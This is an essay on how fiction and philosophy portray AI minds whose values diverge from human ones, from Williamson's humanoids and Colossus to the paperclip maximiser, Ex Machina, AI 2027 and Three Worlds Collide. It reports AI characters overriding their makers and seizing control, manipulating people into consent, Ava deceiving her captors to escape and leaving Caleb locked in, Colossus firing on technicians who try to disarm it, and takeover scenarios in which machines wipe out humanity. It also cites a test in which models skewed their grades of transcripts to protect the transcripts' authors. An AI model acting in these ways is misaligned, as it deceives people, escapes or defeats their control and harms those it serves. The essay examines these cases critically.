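Sledge's war on Wing IV also supports the humanoids' case. In that war, a beam of a few watts could split the silver coins in a man's pocket or the iodine in his thyroid. Once science has made that possible, what a man does in his private laboratory is no longer his own affair, and Sledge can hardly complain that the humanoids have banned research. They also ended war and poverty on planet after planet. Williamson gives no lines to anyone whose children are alive because of it, and such a person might consider skates and novels a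 small loss.

This is a good defence of banning weapons research and perhaps of requiring seat belts. It does little to justify the ban on candy and nothing to justify the operation on Sledge, which the humanoids performed after his weapon had failed and he had surrendered. Every patient's approval afterwards is not evidence in the operation's favour, because the operation would make a patient approve of anything.

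Each of the humanoids' values looks human, since any anxious parent shares it, but hardly any human would rank them as the humanoids do. They put a slight gain in life expectancy above a grown woman's wish for a sweet, and a patient's contentment above his knowledge of who he is. They also believe that they are right. When Underhill defies them, a humanoid tells him kindly that human beings lack "discrimination of good and evil", and that his attack on the Prime Directive proves it.

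### Colossus

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, also has a guardian that nobody can dismiss, but its aim is to prevent war rather than minor injuries. In the film, the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer, Colossus, and seals it inside a mountain to prevent interference. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, and the two begin to talk. When their governments cut the connection, each computer launches a missile. The governments restore the connection, but too late to save a Soviet town. Later, technicians secretly try to disarm the missiles, and Colossus detonates two of the missiles in their silos.

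Colossus then tells the world that its makers built it to prevent war and that it has done so. It says that it will also end famine and disease, that people will lose only their pride, and that in time they will love it. Its designer, Charles Forbin, says he never will.

Colossus is far crueller than the humanoids, yet it meddles less in most people's lives. It doesn't ban sweets or operate on anyone. The exception is Forbin, whom it watches day and night. When he bargains for private evenings with a woman, it asks how many he requires each week. He says seven, but it points out that it did not ask how many he *wants*, and he settles for four.

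Colossus also has a better argument than theirs, because it doesn't need to claim that choice is worthless. Nuclear war kills people who never chose it, and Mill himself allowed force to prevent harm to others. Yet a reader who badly wants lasting peace may still recoil from getting it this way. Horror at the killing explains only part of that reaction. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, since the master could treat him differently whenever he liked. Likewise, even if Colossus had never killed anyone, people would live in peace only for as long as it wanted them to.

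For all that, the ending is less bleak than Williamson's. Colossus leaves Forbin's mind alone, so he can still say no and mean it.

### A world without death

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994, the machine by contrast gives people almost everything they ask for. A programmer named Lawrence builds Prime Intellect, a computer that follows Asimov's laws. After a gunman fires at Lawrence in a television studio, Prime Intellect refuses to appear in public with him again, even when he orders it to, and he is proud of it. Then it works out how to rearrange matter at will.

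Lawrence hurriedly tries to write consent into the First Law. The machine accepts that changing a person's body or position without permission counts as harm, and it accepts a rule against reading people's minds to predict what they will do. But it rejects a rule against using technology to alter a person's *surroundings* without permission, because that would conflict with the First Law. Lawrence realizes that it has already started intervening at a hospital less than two kilometres away. Even the rules it accepted rank below the rule against killing, so it will put saving a life ahead of getting permission. He could shut it down by tripping the circuit breakers in the basement, but he loves what he has made and cannot do it.

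Soon nobody can die. Prime Intellect moves everyone into a simulated world and supplies whatever they want. The fan wiki TV Tropes describes this future as one with no war, sickness or fear, "and nothing to do". Caroline, who was dying of cancer when Prime Intellect cured her, becomes famous for staging her own violent deaths. Unlike the humanoids, which threw out Underhill's archery set, Prime Intellect would give her any weapon she liked, but it restores her every time she dies.

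In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay on the novel, Williams explains the trouble by arguing that happiness is a state while life is a process, and that people enjoy solving a puzzle because it changes them. He had known card counters so skilled that winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour bored them. Winning the first million had been an adventure, but the second was a grind. The example is weaker than he suggests, because plenty of musicians master their instruments and enjoy them for life. But a musician can still fail in front of an audience, and her playing gives people something they could not easily get elsewhere. Prime Intellect takes away both the risk and the need. Gay gave up her violin for much the same reason, but in this novel everyone suffers the loss, even though the machine bans almost nothing.

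At the end of the novel, Prime Intellect seems to break down, and Lawrence and Caroline find themselves mortal again in an empty world, where one more day of life is worth working for. Williams suggests in his essay that the machine may have staged the breakdown. It might have learned that what people ask for is a poor guide to what they need, and arranged some hardship for their own good. If so, it ignored Caroline's wishes in order to rescue her from a world that grants every wish, and Williams adds that she would be furious to find out.

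### A machine that has to ask

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a novella posted online under the pen name Iceman, is fan fiction based on the children's series *My Little Pony*. A games company builds an AI, CelestAI, to run an online pony game and gives it the goal of satisfying human values through friendship and ponies. Its designer forbids it to alter people's minds without their consent. CelestAI concludes that people would be most satisfied living permanently inside the game as ponies. To move there, they must let it scan their brains, a process that destroys the brain.

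The machine cannot force anyone to leave the outside world, so it keeps asking. It has studied each player through the game, knows which argument will work on them, and creates friends to suit them. Every time somebody leaves, the world outside becomes a little emptier and harder to live in. This gives those who remain another reason to go, and in the end almost everyone agrees to leave.

Williamson's machines already seek people's agreement, and the humanoid in Underhill's office tells him that the free trial will make most people glad to sign. But the humanoids have other methods if the trial fails, whereas CelestAI has to rely on persuasion, so what a person's agreement is worth matters much more in the novella about CelestAI. In CelestAI's defence, salesmen and missionaries also choose their words to suit the listener, and the people who move into the game are happy there, with most of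 what they cared about intact. But people can and often do turn a salesman away. If CelestAI could talk almost anyone into a bad bargain as easily as a good one, a person's agreement would not show whether the bargain was good.

In Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus*, which began in November 2025, a virus made from instructions in an alien signal joins nearly everyone on Earth into one contented mind. It cheerfully serves the few people it could not absorb. The series contains no AI, but many reviewers compared the mind to a chatbot because it is so eager to please. Gilligan has said that he wasn't thinking of AI when he came up with the idea.

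The humanoids confiscate skates, but the joined mind in *Pluribus* can hardly refuse a request. When Carol, a novelist who is immune, sarcastically asks it for a hand grenade, it brings her a live one. It admits it would even give her an atom bomb. But it also intends to absorb her, because it is certain she would be happier. It needs her stem cells to do that, and it will not take them from her body without her permission, which she refuses to give. At the end of the first season, she learns that it is making stem cells from eggs she had frozen years earlier.

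## Machines to which people do not matter

The joined mind in *Pluribus* wants Carol to be happy, and Williamson's humanoids want the same for Underhill. In other stories, the machine's goal has nothing to do with people. It has no wish to help or hurt them, and if it kills them, it kills them the way a farmer kills field mice when he ploughs.

### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known machine of this kind comes from a philosophy paper, Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom argues that an artificial mind need not want what people want. It might be content to serve them for ever, or it might just as well have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and fight any attempt to change it. He then imagines well-meaning programmers building the paperclip machine by mistake. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space,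 into paperclip factories.

The goal of making paperclips is deliberately dull. *Paperclip Maximizer* (2022) explains that nobody is likely to build a machine with this goal, and that paperclips carry little danger or emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. A reader might partly side with a machine that killed people to cure cancer.

An argument that Bostrom makes about friendly machines also suggests that a clever machine would not abandon paperclips as pointless. Suppose the machine were offered an upgrade that would make it love music instead. It would judge the offer by its current goal and refuse, because a music lover would make fewer paperclips. The argument applies only to a mind with a single clear top goal, and Bostrom grants that people's drives compete and shift so much that they may not have one.

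As Bostrom describes it, the paperclip-making machine is amoral. He never suggests that it thinks paperclips are right or that people ought to want them too. The machine is an extreme example of what he later called the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

### One more paperclip

Suppose the machine is choosing between two plans. One builds factories only outside the towns and farms, and makes a trillion paperclips. The other builds over the towns and farms too, which kills everyone, and makes a trillion and one paperclips.

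The machine chooses the thorough plan because it counts only paperclips. It doesn't need to dislike anyone. It may know exactly how much people want to live, and could perhaps write movingly about it, but its score doesn't depend on what they want.

Now let human life count for something:

score = paperclips + *v* × survivors

Here *v* is the value of one life to the machine, measured in paperclips. For the paperclip maximiser it is zero. If it were a billionth of a paperclip, eight billion survivors would add 8 to the careful plan's score, and that plan would then win by 7.

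So even the tiniest concern for people would save everyone, but only because the plans would make almost the same number of paperclips. In general, the machine spares people when *v* × 8 billion exceeds the number of extra paperclips it could make by killing them. The Earth contains about 2 × 10²⁴ kilograms of iron, most of it in the core, which is enough for about 2 × 10²⁷ one-gram paperclips. To leave all that iron alone for our sake, the machine would have to value each life at about 250 quadrillion paperclips.

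A machine that valued a life at a million paperclips would not go that far. It would look for a way to keep people alive using less steel. A million paperclips is a tonne of steel, so it might use up to a tonne on each person, and the result would probably look like a cell. The machine would value a survivor in a cell as much as one with a garden. Williamson's humanoids went wrong in a similar way, because their directive covered safety but left out most of what people want safety for.

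Hatred would make *v* negative. A machine that hated people would choose the thorough plan even if it produced fewer paperclips, because it would value the deaths in themselves, whereas the paperclip maximiser would not give up a single paperclip to hurt anybody.

### A machine that hates

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", published in the magazine IF in March 1967, the computer AM gives up a great deal to hurt people. It has kept five prisoners alive for 109 years to torture them.

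AM began as three computers that the Americans, Russians and Chinese built to fight a world war. They became conscious, merged and killed everyone except AM's prisoners. AM has turned Benny, once a brilliant scientist, into something half ape. It starves the prisoners, then sends them manna that tastes of boiled urine. In a speech quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, AM says that it has 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, and that engraving the word "hate" on every tiny fraction of them would not equal a billionth of the hate it feels.

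AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream," would rather leave survivors than kill everyone. It can keep its prisoners from dying of hunger or age, but it cannot bring them back from the dead. When Benny, mad with hunger, starts tearing at another man's face, the narrator, Ted, sees that death is the only way out. He and Ellen, the one woman in the group, kill the other three, and then Ted kills Ellen. Furious, AM turns Ted into a soft, mouthless blob that can't harm itself, so that AM will never lose him too.

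Ted thinks that AM hates people because they gave it a mind and nothing to do with it. AM could not wander, wonder or belong: "He could merely be." Ted adds, in a line quoted in LitCharts' *God, Humans, and Free Will*, that all machines have an innate loathing for the soft creatures who built them. But Ted is not a neutral witness, because AM has tortured him for a century. In *Manacle-Forged Minds*, a critical essay on AM and HAL, Ower argues that the loathing is really envy of people's bodies, their love and, most of all, their ability to die. Envy explains why AM keeps producing crude imitations of eating, excretion and sex, which loathing alone does not explain.

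### Why critics call the malice human

To hate as AM does, a character must feel wronged, want what somebody else has, and care what that person feels. People probably have these emotions because their ancestors lived in groups, where a reputation for taking revenge could protect a family. A machine with a different history has no obvious reason to have them. Ower sees AM's hatred as an enlarged image of human failings, passed on by people who built a mind to fight a war. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2015 that the real risk from AI was competence rather than malice. He pointed out that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without hating ants.

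Writers can reasonably reply that a story needs a motive readers can follow. AM's prisoners can defy it and eventually spite it, but nobody can spite a paperclip maximiser, which would also have no reason to make a speech. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. He worried that people find such an ending less plausible than they should because it would make a poor film.

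A machine that hates people takes enough interest in them to judge them, which also lets a writer say something about people. In Reactor's *In the Battle of Man vs Machines, Are We the Baddies?* (2017), the novelists Andrew Neil Gray and J. S. Herbison suggest that stories of murderous robots come from a fear that the machines will judge us, and that we will deserve it.

This explains why Ellison wrote AM as he did, but readers can also understand indifference, because most people have built, driven or dug over some creature's home without a thought. Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017) puts the player in the machine's place. At first you make paperclips one at a time by clicking a button. You win people's trust by curing cancer, and twice as much by curing male baldness. Then you release a fleet of hypnotic drones, and the figures for money and public demand vanish from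 the screen because there are no more customers. The game has no death scene, and many players hardly notice that humanity has gone, because the number of paperclips, which they have wanted to increase all along, is rising faster than ever.

### Ava and the locked door

Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) is harder to classify. Nathan, the rich founder of a technology company, invites a young programmer, Caleb, to his remote house to test Ava, a robot with a woman's face who lives behind glass. Caleb thinks he is there to judge whether she has a mind, but Nathan wants to see whether she can get Caleb to help her escape, and has used Caleb's internet searches to make her appeal to him. She succeeds, kills Nathan, and leaves Caleb locked in the house, presumably to die. She then boards the helicopter that was coming to take him home.

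"All I can say is I'm with Ava," Garland told journalists in Toronto, as reported in Scene Creek's *Alex Garland Talks Allegiances and A.I. in Ex Machina*. He sees a sentient creature in a glass box, a predatory jailer, and a friend of the jailer's who may or may not be trustworthy. In NPR's *More Fear of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence in Ex Machina* (2015), he similarly said that the film's anxiety is about the humans. When Robinson (2015), in *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina’s questions*, asked where he saw hope in what is ultimately a horror film, he answered that "the horror is with people" and that AIs might turn out more reasonable than we are.

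On this view, Ava is a prisoner escaping from her captors. Gray and Herbison call her escape hopeful. Christopher L. Bennett, who defended HAL's conscience in the comments at Reactor, also defends Ava there. Bennett says that Caleb thinks of himself as a nice guy but was responding mostly to his own fantasies about Ava, so she had no reason to trust him.

That is a good reason for leaving without Caleb, but a weaker one for leaving him locked in. If a human hostage escaped with the help of her kidnapper's guest and then left the guest to starve in the cellar, most people would ask why she hadn't at least called the police. Ava could answer that Caleb knows what she is and could tell everyone. Some viewers will accept that, and others will think it makes things worse.

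K. J. Khan, who had argued that HAL was amoral, thinks Ava's choices are moral ones if she is conscious. Khan sympathizes with most of them but thinks she should not have left Caleb to die. Khan also allows that Ava may only imitate consciousness. In that case, leaving Caleb behind is neither cruel nor cold, because Nathan gave her the goal of escaping and Caleb's welfare was "simply not a factor in her programming". Any blame then falls on Nathan, who built her to use people.

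Ava's behavior at the door fits all these readings. Letting Caleb out would be a small risk for her, because he might tell someone about her. She would leave him there if she didn't care about his life at all, but also if she cared about it a good deal and valued her freedom more.

On her way out, Ava stops on the stairs, looks back at the empty room and smiles. There is nobody left to fool, so the smile suggests that she has feelings of her own, though not that any of them are for Caleb. Garland cut a moment from near the end that, according to Far Out's *The alternate ending that was cut from 'Ex Machina'*, showed how Ava saw the world. Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending* notes that it is still in the published screenplay. When the helicopter pilot speaks to her, the audience hears pulses of noise instead of words. If Garland had kept the moment, many more viewers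 would probably have decided that Caleb never mattered to her. But it shows only that her senses differ from ours, and a creature with different senses can still care for others, as bats do for their young.

Garland's sympathy doesn't settle the matter either. He would not tell Robinson whether Ava has an emotional life or only pretends to. He also said that, unlike people, she has no unconscious motives. Nobody in the film gets to ask her about Caleb, though by Garland's account she could explain why she was angry or scared if someone asked.

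Ava doesn't have a non-human ethics under any of these readings. People have often put their own freedom above the life of someone they didn't trust, and if she never took Caleb into account, she is amoral. She disturbs viewers partly because, like Caleb, they spend most of the film believing that she cares about him.

### Motive in recent scenarios

In 2025, people who expect advanced AI to be dangerous published two widely read pieces of fiction about how it might kill everyone. In both, training has left the machines with a jumble of wants that nobody chose. They are not villains like AM, and they have no goal as simple as making paperclips.

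*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an argument with a story in the middle. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that they offer the story as just one example of how disaster might happen. In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and has it work on a large batch of mathematics problems. Sable later wipes out humanity with an engineered form of cancer.

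Sable has no grudge against people. Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, summarizes the argument that a superintelligent AI will probably have alien preferences, and that people will not be important to its goals. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that the first people Sable targets are "AI researchers, of course". A machine that felt nothing about them would have good reason to start there, because they are the people most likely to understand it or build a rival. Readers still look for a grudge, and this choice of targets sounds like revenge.

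Sable's motives are hard to dramatize because it doesn't think in a human language. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a list of changes made for a video version, says that Sable reasons in raw strings of numbers in the book, and that the video made it more like present-day AI systems. Clarke could tell readers that HAL had a conscience in words HAL might have used himself. A writer who puts Sable's thoughts into English has to translate them, and may add human feelings that Sable doesn't have.

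In its description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Penguin asks whether a superintelligence will "want anything at all". Changing Lanes' *Book Review* complains that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things. In a note on a later repost, the reviewer concedes that this may be starting to happen, citing a report by the AI company Anthropic. In one test, AI models graded transcripts after being told that a bad grade would get the transcript's author "punished", and they gave good grades about 74 per cent of the time. When good grades led to the punishment instead, they gave them 3 per cent of the time. The reviewer's complaint matters more to the book's argument than to its story, since a novelist can decide that a character wants something.

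*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives more detail about what its machine wants. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. Training rewards the company's fourth major system, Agent-4, for getting results, so it comes to like succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research. It treats everything else as an annoying constraint, like a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must. This makes Agent-4's motive easy to understand without making the machine hateful.

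The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control. In the other, it races ahead, and Agent-4's successors end up running the world with their Chinese counterpart. For about three months the machines follow something like the careful plan and build around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then people get too much in the way, and the machines kill nearly everyone within hours, using biological weapons they have already spread through the cities.

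Even then, people still have some slight value to the machines. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies in case the machines ever want to study or revive them. The machines also breed humanlike creatures, which resemble us about as much as corgis resemble wolves. These creatures sit all day in what look like offices, reading reports of the machines' progress and excitedly approving of everything, because their approval satisfies a drive Agent-4 still has.

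## Minds with a complete morality that is not ours

Unlike Agent-4, some characters claim that others ought to want what they want. They have duties, feel guilty when they neglect them, and argue patiently for conclusions that people cannot accept. The clearest examples are aliens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped invent Sable, wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) to illustrate some points about what morality is, and serialized it on a blog. AI never worked in the story's future, so readers cannot blame a programmer for any character's values.

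### A species that eats its children

A human starship investigating a star that has just flared up finds an alien ship there for the same reason. The aliens send a friendly greeting and a large part of their library. The crew laugh when the translation program renders one line of the greeting as "therefore you eat babies", but a day later, after reading the library, they no longer find it funny.

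The aliens are made of crystal. A parent may have a hundred children and eats all but about one, when they are old enough to talk, run away and plead. The ship's engineer finds that a child's brain resists digestion, so the child probably stays in pain for about a month. The crew call the species the Babyeaters.

In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, the ship's psychologist works out how the baby-eating began. The Babyeaters' ancestors had hundreds of young at a time, as many fish do, and took up farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees. Each tribe kept its young in one pen and could not grow enough food for all of them. But a parent who put more children in the pen could expect more of them to survive, so no parent had a reason to add fewer.

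In a made-up example of the trap, ten families share a pen with food for 100 children, and each family puts in ten. One family then puts in 100 instead. It has 100 of the 190 children, and if children are fed at random, it can expect to raise about 53. The other families copy it, and soon 1,000 children share food for 100, and nearly all of them starve. A tribe that kills 900 of them early gets back to 100 healthy children, ten per family. But any parent can still gain by hiding a child from the killing, so the arrangement lasts only if the tribe punishes parents who do.

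The Babyeaters treated merciful parents as human tribes treat traitors. They evolved strong feelings that enforced the rule, and those feelings later also supported honour, friendship and loyalty. Their word for "good" literally means eating children, and they write "wrong" and "mercy" with the same symbol. When they became able to alter their bodies to have one child at a time, they chose not to. Hunger explains how the custom started, but it isn't why they keep it. They love their children and think overcoming this love is the noblest thing a parent can do. Readers who accept faster-than-light travel may balk at this, a reaction philosophers call imaginative resistance.

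One reader objected that evolution should have favoured parents who escaped the trap by feeding only their own young. Yudkowsky admitted that he had needed baby-eating aliens and had worked backwards to an explanation, though he still thought it a possible one. The objection weakens the story's biology much more than its moral problem, which requires only that such a species could exist.

In other respects the Babyeaters are rather admirable. The novelist Peter Watts called their civilization "peaceful, scientific, and undeniably moral" in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009), a blog post he wrote while the story was still coming out. He enjoyed watching the crew struggle to explain why eating babies is wrong, and compared the story to something Jonathan Swift might have written if he had been trained in game theory. The Babyeaters have had no wars since they adopted the scientific method, which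 gave them the idea of an honest mistake. In their last war, those who accepted science killed everybody who didn't. The Babyeaters leave their ship undefended when they meet the humans, and they do not attack even after they have had every chance to learn that humans let their children live.

Instead, the Babyeaters write a long poem to persuade humanity to start eating its children. The poem appeals to survival, which they assume any intelligent being must value, by arguing that the human species would evolve faster and last longer if people had hundreds of children and ate nearly all of them. It also quotes human authorities on sacrifice and loyalty, including Adolf Hitler, because the Babyeaters assume that a man people put in charge of a country was a respected thinker.

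Nobody aboard is persuaded, or can think of an argument that would persuade the Babyeaters. The psychologist warns that persuading them might be worse, because they have no concept of forgiveness and would hunt one another to extinction if they came to believe they had done something so terrible.

### The Super Happy People

Then a third ship arrives, far more advanced than the other two. Its crew share thoughts by having sex, and each feels what the others feel. Long ago they abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and unhappy love. Their name for themselves translates as the Maximum Fun-Fun Ultra Super Happy People. When they learn about the Babyeater children, the distress disables everyone on board except three officers who have a kind of emergency training.

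Humans appal them too, because humans could have got rid of pain but decided to keep it. Akon, the human commander, protests that people chose this. The alien envoy answers that choice matters less to her species than to his, and that in any case human children have not chosen it. She says children know nothing of the philosophies that find meaning in suffering, and when something hurts they only want it to stop.

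The humans had used the same argument a few hours earlier. When one of them suggested that the Babyeaters' children might want to be eaten, the psychologist replied that of course they don't, because they run away. Anyone who thinks this argument justifies rescuing the Babyeater children has to explain why it doesn't justify rescuing human children.

A month in a parent's stomach is far worse than a grazed knee, and a commenter on *In Praise of Baby-Eating* objected that the Super Happy People were overreacting to mild suffering. Another replied that "mild" depends on what one is used to, since two bowls of rice a day would delight a starving man but be a hardship for Bill Gates. That reply goes too far, because Babyeater children scream even though they have never known anything else. But the Super Happy People can accept that the two cases differ in degree and still intervene in both. They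 plan to deal with the Babyeaters first and with humanity a few weeks later.

The envoy proposes that all three species change, so that each becomes more acceptable to the other two.

| Species | Gives up | Takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating children who are aware; pain, embarrassment and unhappy love | Eating young that run and scream but are aware of nothing |
| Humans | Pain, embarrassment and unhappy love | Having many more infants, and eating most of them before they become aware |
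| Super Happy People | A life of simple pleasures | Art, jokes and more complicated pleasures; eating infants, as humans will |

Akon sees that this is fairer than anything the humans had planned, because they had never thought of compensating the Babyeaters. When the Babyeaters refuse the offer, the Super Happy People destroy the Babyeater ship and prepare to change the rest of the species by force.

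Another of Watts's commenters asked why aliens who can rewrite their own values don't just learn to put up with human pain. The envoy has partly answered this. She says that if they met a species they could not repair, they would stop feeling its pain and give themselves an urge to relieve it instead. Without that urge, they would feel better but the child would still be hurt.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the Babyeaters are a special case. In an essay on how to treat beings whose values differ from ours, he points out that Yudkowsky wrote about aliens whose suffering children the humans could rescue, when he could have written about aliens who harmlessly make paperclips. Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who fill their garages with paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors, and would interfere only if they had victims.

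This explains the crew's anger at the Babyeaters very well, but less of their reaction to the compromise, which leaves no victims of that kind because the infants would feel nothing. The pilot rejects it at once because the aliens want to turn people into something inhuman. He is objecting to what he would come to value, and to having no say in it.

### Two endings

The ship's engineer learns from the Babyeaters' science that almost any starship can make a star explode, a fact that human physicists had kept secret. An explosion also destroys the routes ships use to reach or leave that star. Yudkowsky wrote two endings that follow from this discovery.

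In the "Normal Ending", Akon keeps his word and humanity accepts the offer. A quarter of his crew kill themselves, and on Earth many parents kill their children and then themselves. Everyone else waits in the streets for the alien ships. Akon boards one, weeps for the last time, and is happy for the rest of his life.

In the "True Ending", the ship's Confessor, whose job is to guard the crew's sanity and who has sworn never to lead, takes over. He stuns Akon and has the ship return to Huygens, the human colony it set out from, where the crew blow up the sun. This cuts the rest of humanity off from the aliens for good, but leaves the Super Happy People free to rescue the Babyeater children. It also kills most of the fifteen billion people at Huygens, who have less than four hours to escape. In the crew's final report, the pilot shouts, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

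Yudkowsky had announced that the second ending would count as the true one only if a reader thought of it before he posted the first, and readers did. Many others preferred the first ending. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, on the fan wiki All The Tropes, calls this one of the most common reactions to the story, though it gives no figures. It suggests that people who reject a life of pure pleasure usually picture a rat that presses a pedal to stimulate its own brain until it dies. Someone who lived like that would lose friends, work and curiosity, but the Super Happy People have friends, invent things and explore, and they came to look at the star just as the humans did. Mill wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, but according to the wiki, the choice in this story is between Socrates dissatisfied and Archimedes satisfied.

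That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the new life would be empty, but it doesn't answer people who would refuse even a full life if they had to become somebody else to enjoy it. Counting the dead doesn't settle the matter either, because Akon expects the suicide rate to be even higher on Earth than on his ship, and the story never gives Earth's population.

Yudkowsky also made it harder to side with the humans. In their society rape is legal, and Akon cannot see why anyone ever objected. The Confessor, who is more than five hundred years old and grew up in something like our own time, remembers being horrified when the law changed. So the people he sacrifices so much to save also have a morality that readers cannot accept. Some readers cited this as a reason to let the aliens win. Yudkowsky said he had made the Super Happy People as nice as aliens could be while still opposing human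 values, and that some readers had come to agree with them.

### Golem XIV

Few machines in fiction have a morality as fully worked out as the Babyeaters', but the narrator of *Golem XIV*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, comes close. Lem published the first part in 1973 and the whole in 1981. The book consists of lectures by a supercomputer, with a foreword and an afterword by people who knew it.

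The American military has spent 276 billion dollars on a series of ever more intelligent computers to plan its wars. One of them, Golem XIV, refuses. It says that it has no interest in American supremacy, that strategy is trivial beside questions about the nature of existence, and that the best guarantee of peace is for everyone to disarm. The generals threaten to dismantle it, but it doesn't change its mind. They hand it over to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scholars about humanity.

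A human pacifist might applaud Golem XIV's refusal, but in its lectures the machine departs from human morality. It tells its audience that evolution has never worked for the benefit of living things, whose bodies are only the means of copying the genetic code. It thinks organisms have grown worse as they have grown more complicated, so that a single cell living on sunlight is better engineered than the animals that eat plants or one another. It says people are proud of their reason but would have to give up being human to follow it much further.

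Golem XIV ranks wisdom above the survival of the species that seeks it, whereas many sages have ranked it above comfort or their own lives. It shows no sign of guilt, but it isn't amoral like the paperclip maximiser, because it gives reasons and expects a rational listener to accept them. It doesn't force anyone to follow its advice, and eventually it stops talking to people. A machine with a non-human ethics can therefore be nearly harmless if its duties don't require it to do anything to anyone.

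### The Minds of the Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, describe a rich interstellar society with no money and hardly any laws. Highly intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and artificial worlds. Its human citizens can take drugs, change sex, go rafting on lava and die when they choose, all of which Williamson's humanoids would oppose.

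The Minds manage people more discreetly. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a robot tempts Gurgeh, a champion player of board games, into cheating, then blackmails him with a recording of it. To escape the blackmail, he agrees to a mission in a distant empire that chooses its ruler through a complicated game. He learns only afterwards that the Minds sent him there to bring the empire down. The last page reveals to the reader, but never to Gurgeh, that the blackmailer was working for the same side.

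The empire is monstrous, and the galaxy is better off without it. But the Minds' plans sometimes fail. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture meddles in another species' politics, hoping to end its caste system, and sets off a civil war that kills billions. The Mind at the centre of the novel was once a warship. It destroyed inhabited worlds to keep the enemy from using them, killing more than three thousand people who had refused to leave. It made itself watch them die because it thought it owed them a witness, and centuries later it still feels so guilty that it decides to die.

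Despite their power, the Minds have human values. They like freedom and pleasure and hate cruelty. In *Excession* (1996), they shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission, even though it does so to confront a man guilty of genocide. They depart from ordinary morality when they deceive and endanger individuals for results they have calculated, but human spymasters have done the same for centuries, though much less skilfully. Most readers would probably rather live in the Culture than anywhere else in this literature, but its citizens would have no means of resisting if the Minds ever changed their views, which was Pettit's complaint about kind masters.

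### Samantha

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's letters for a living, falls in love with Samantha, the artificial mind in his computer and phone. She seems to love him too. One day he asks whether she is talking to anyone else at that moment, and she says yes, to 8,316 others. When he asks whether she is in love with any of them, she says she is in love with 641.

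In the film *Her*, the operating system Samantha tells Theodore that a heart is not like a box that fills up, and that loving 641 others makes her love him more. Parents say the same to a jealous child, and some people live happily with several partners, so the principle is human. But human love takes time, and a woman who divided her waking hours equally among 641 lovers would have about ten minutes a week for each. Samantha can apparently give each of them her full attention. If the purpose of faithfulness is to avoid neglecting the person one loves, she may be as faithful as any human has been.

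Theodore is still hurt, and would be even if he had never felt neglected, because he wanted her to have chosen him over everyone else. She doesn't see why love should involve such a ranking, and here her values differ from most people's, though not from everyone's. She also behaves badly by ordinary standards, because she didn't tell him until he asked.

### Would a cleverer mind agree with us?

The Babyeaters expect any intelligent being to see that children should be eaten, once somebody explains it properly. Many human philosophers have had the same confidence in better conclusions. Their case, put as an argument about artificial or alien minds, has three premises:

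1. Some things are right or wrong whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind could discover these truths, as it could discover the truths of mathematics.
3. A rational mind that sees that it ought to do something will be moved to do it.

If all three are true, sufficiently intelligent minds should come to agree about right and wrong, and to act on it, whoever made them.

Philosophers usually trace this view to Immanuel Kant, who argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers applied the idea to machines. He suggested that if Kant was right, an extremely intelligent system might turn out to be extremely moral, even if its makers had given it bad values to start with.

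A case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes the idea more plausible. A man cares about his future pains just as everyone does, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He is not mistaken about any facts, and he knows the agony will feel just as bad when it comes. Parfit still thought he was irrational. If so, what somebody ultimately wants can be irrational, as well as how he goes about getting it. A brilliant mind might then notice that wanting paperclips above all else is just as arbitrary.

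The most serious objection to the third premise comes from David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A man may know by reason that a fire is hot, but he will pull his hand away only because he dislikes being burned. On this view, a machine could know all moral truths and feel no more bound by them than a historian feels bound by the laws of ancient Babylon. Kant's followers reply that such a machine would be failing as a reasoner, like someone who accepts the premises of a proof but refuses to believe the conclusion. They may be right, but the machine could still endanger people in its way if this failure did not make it worse at planning.

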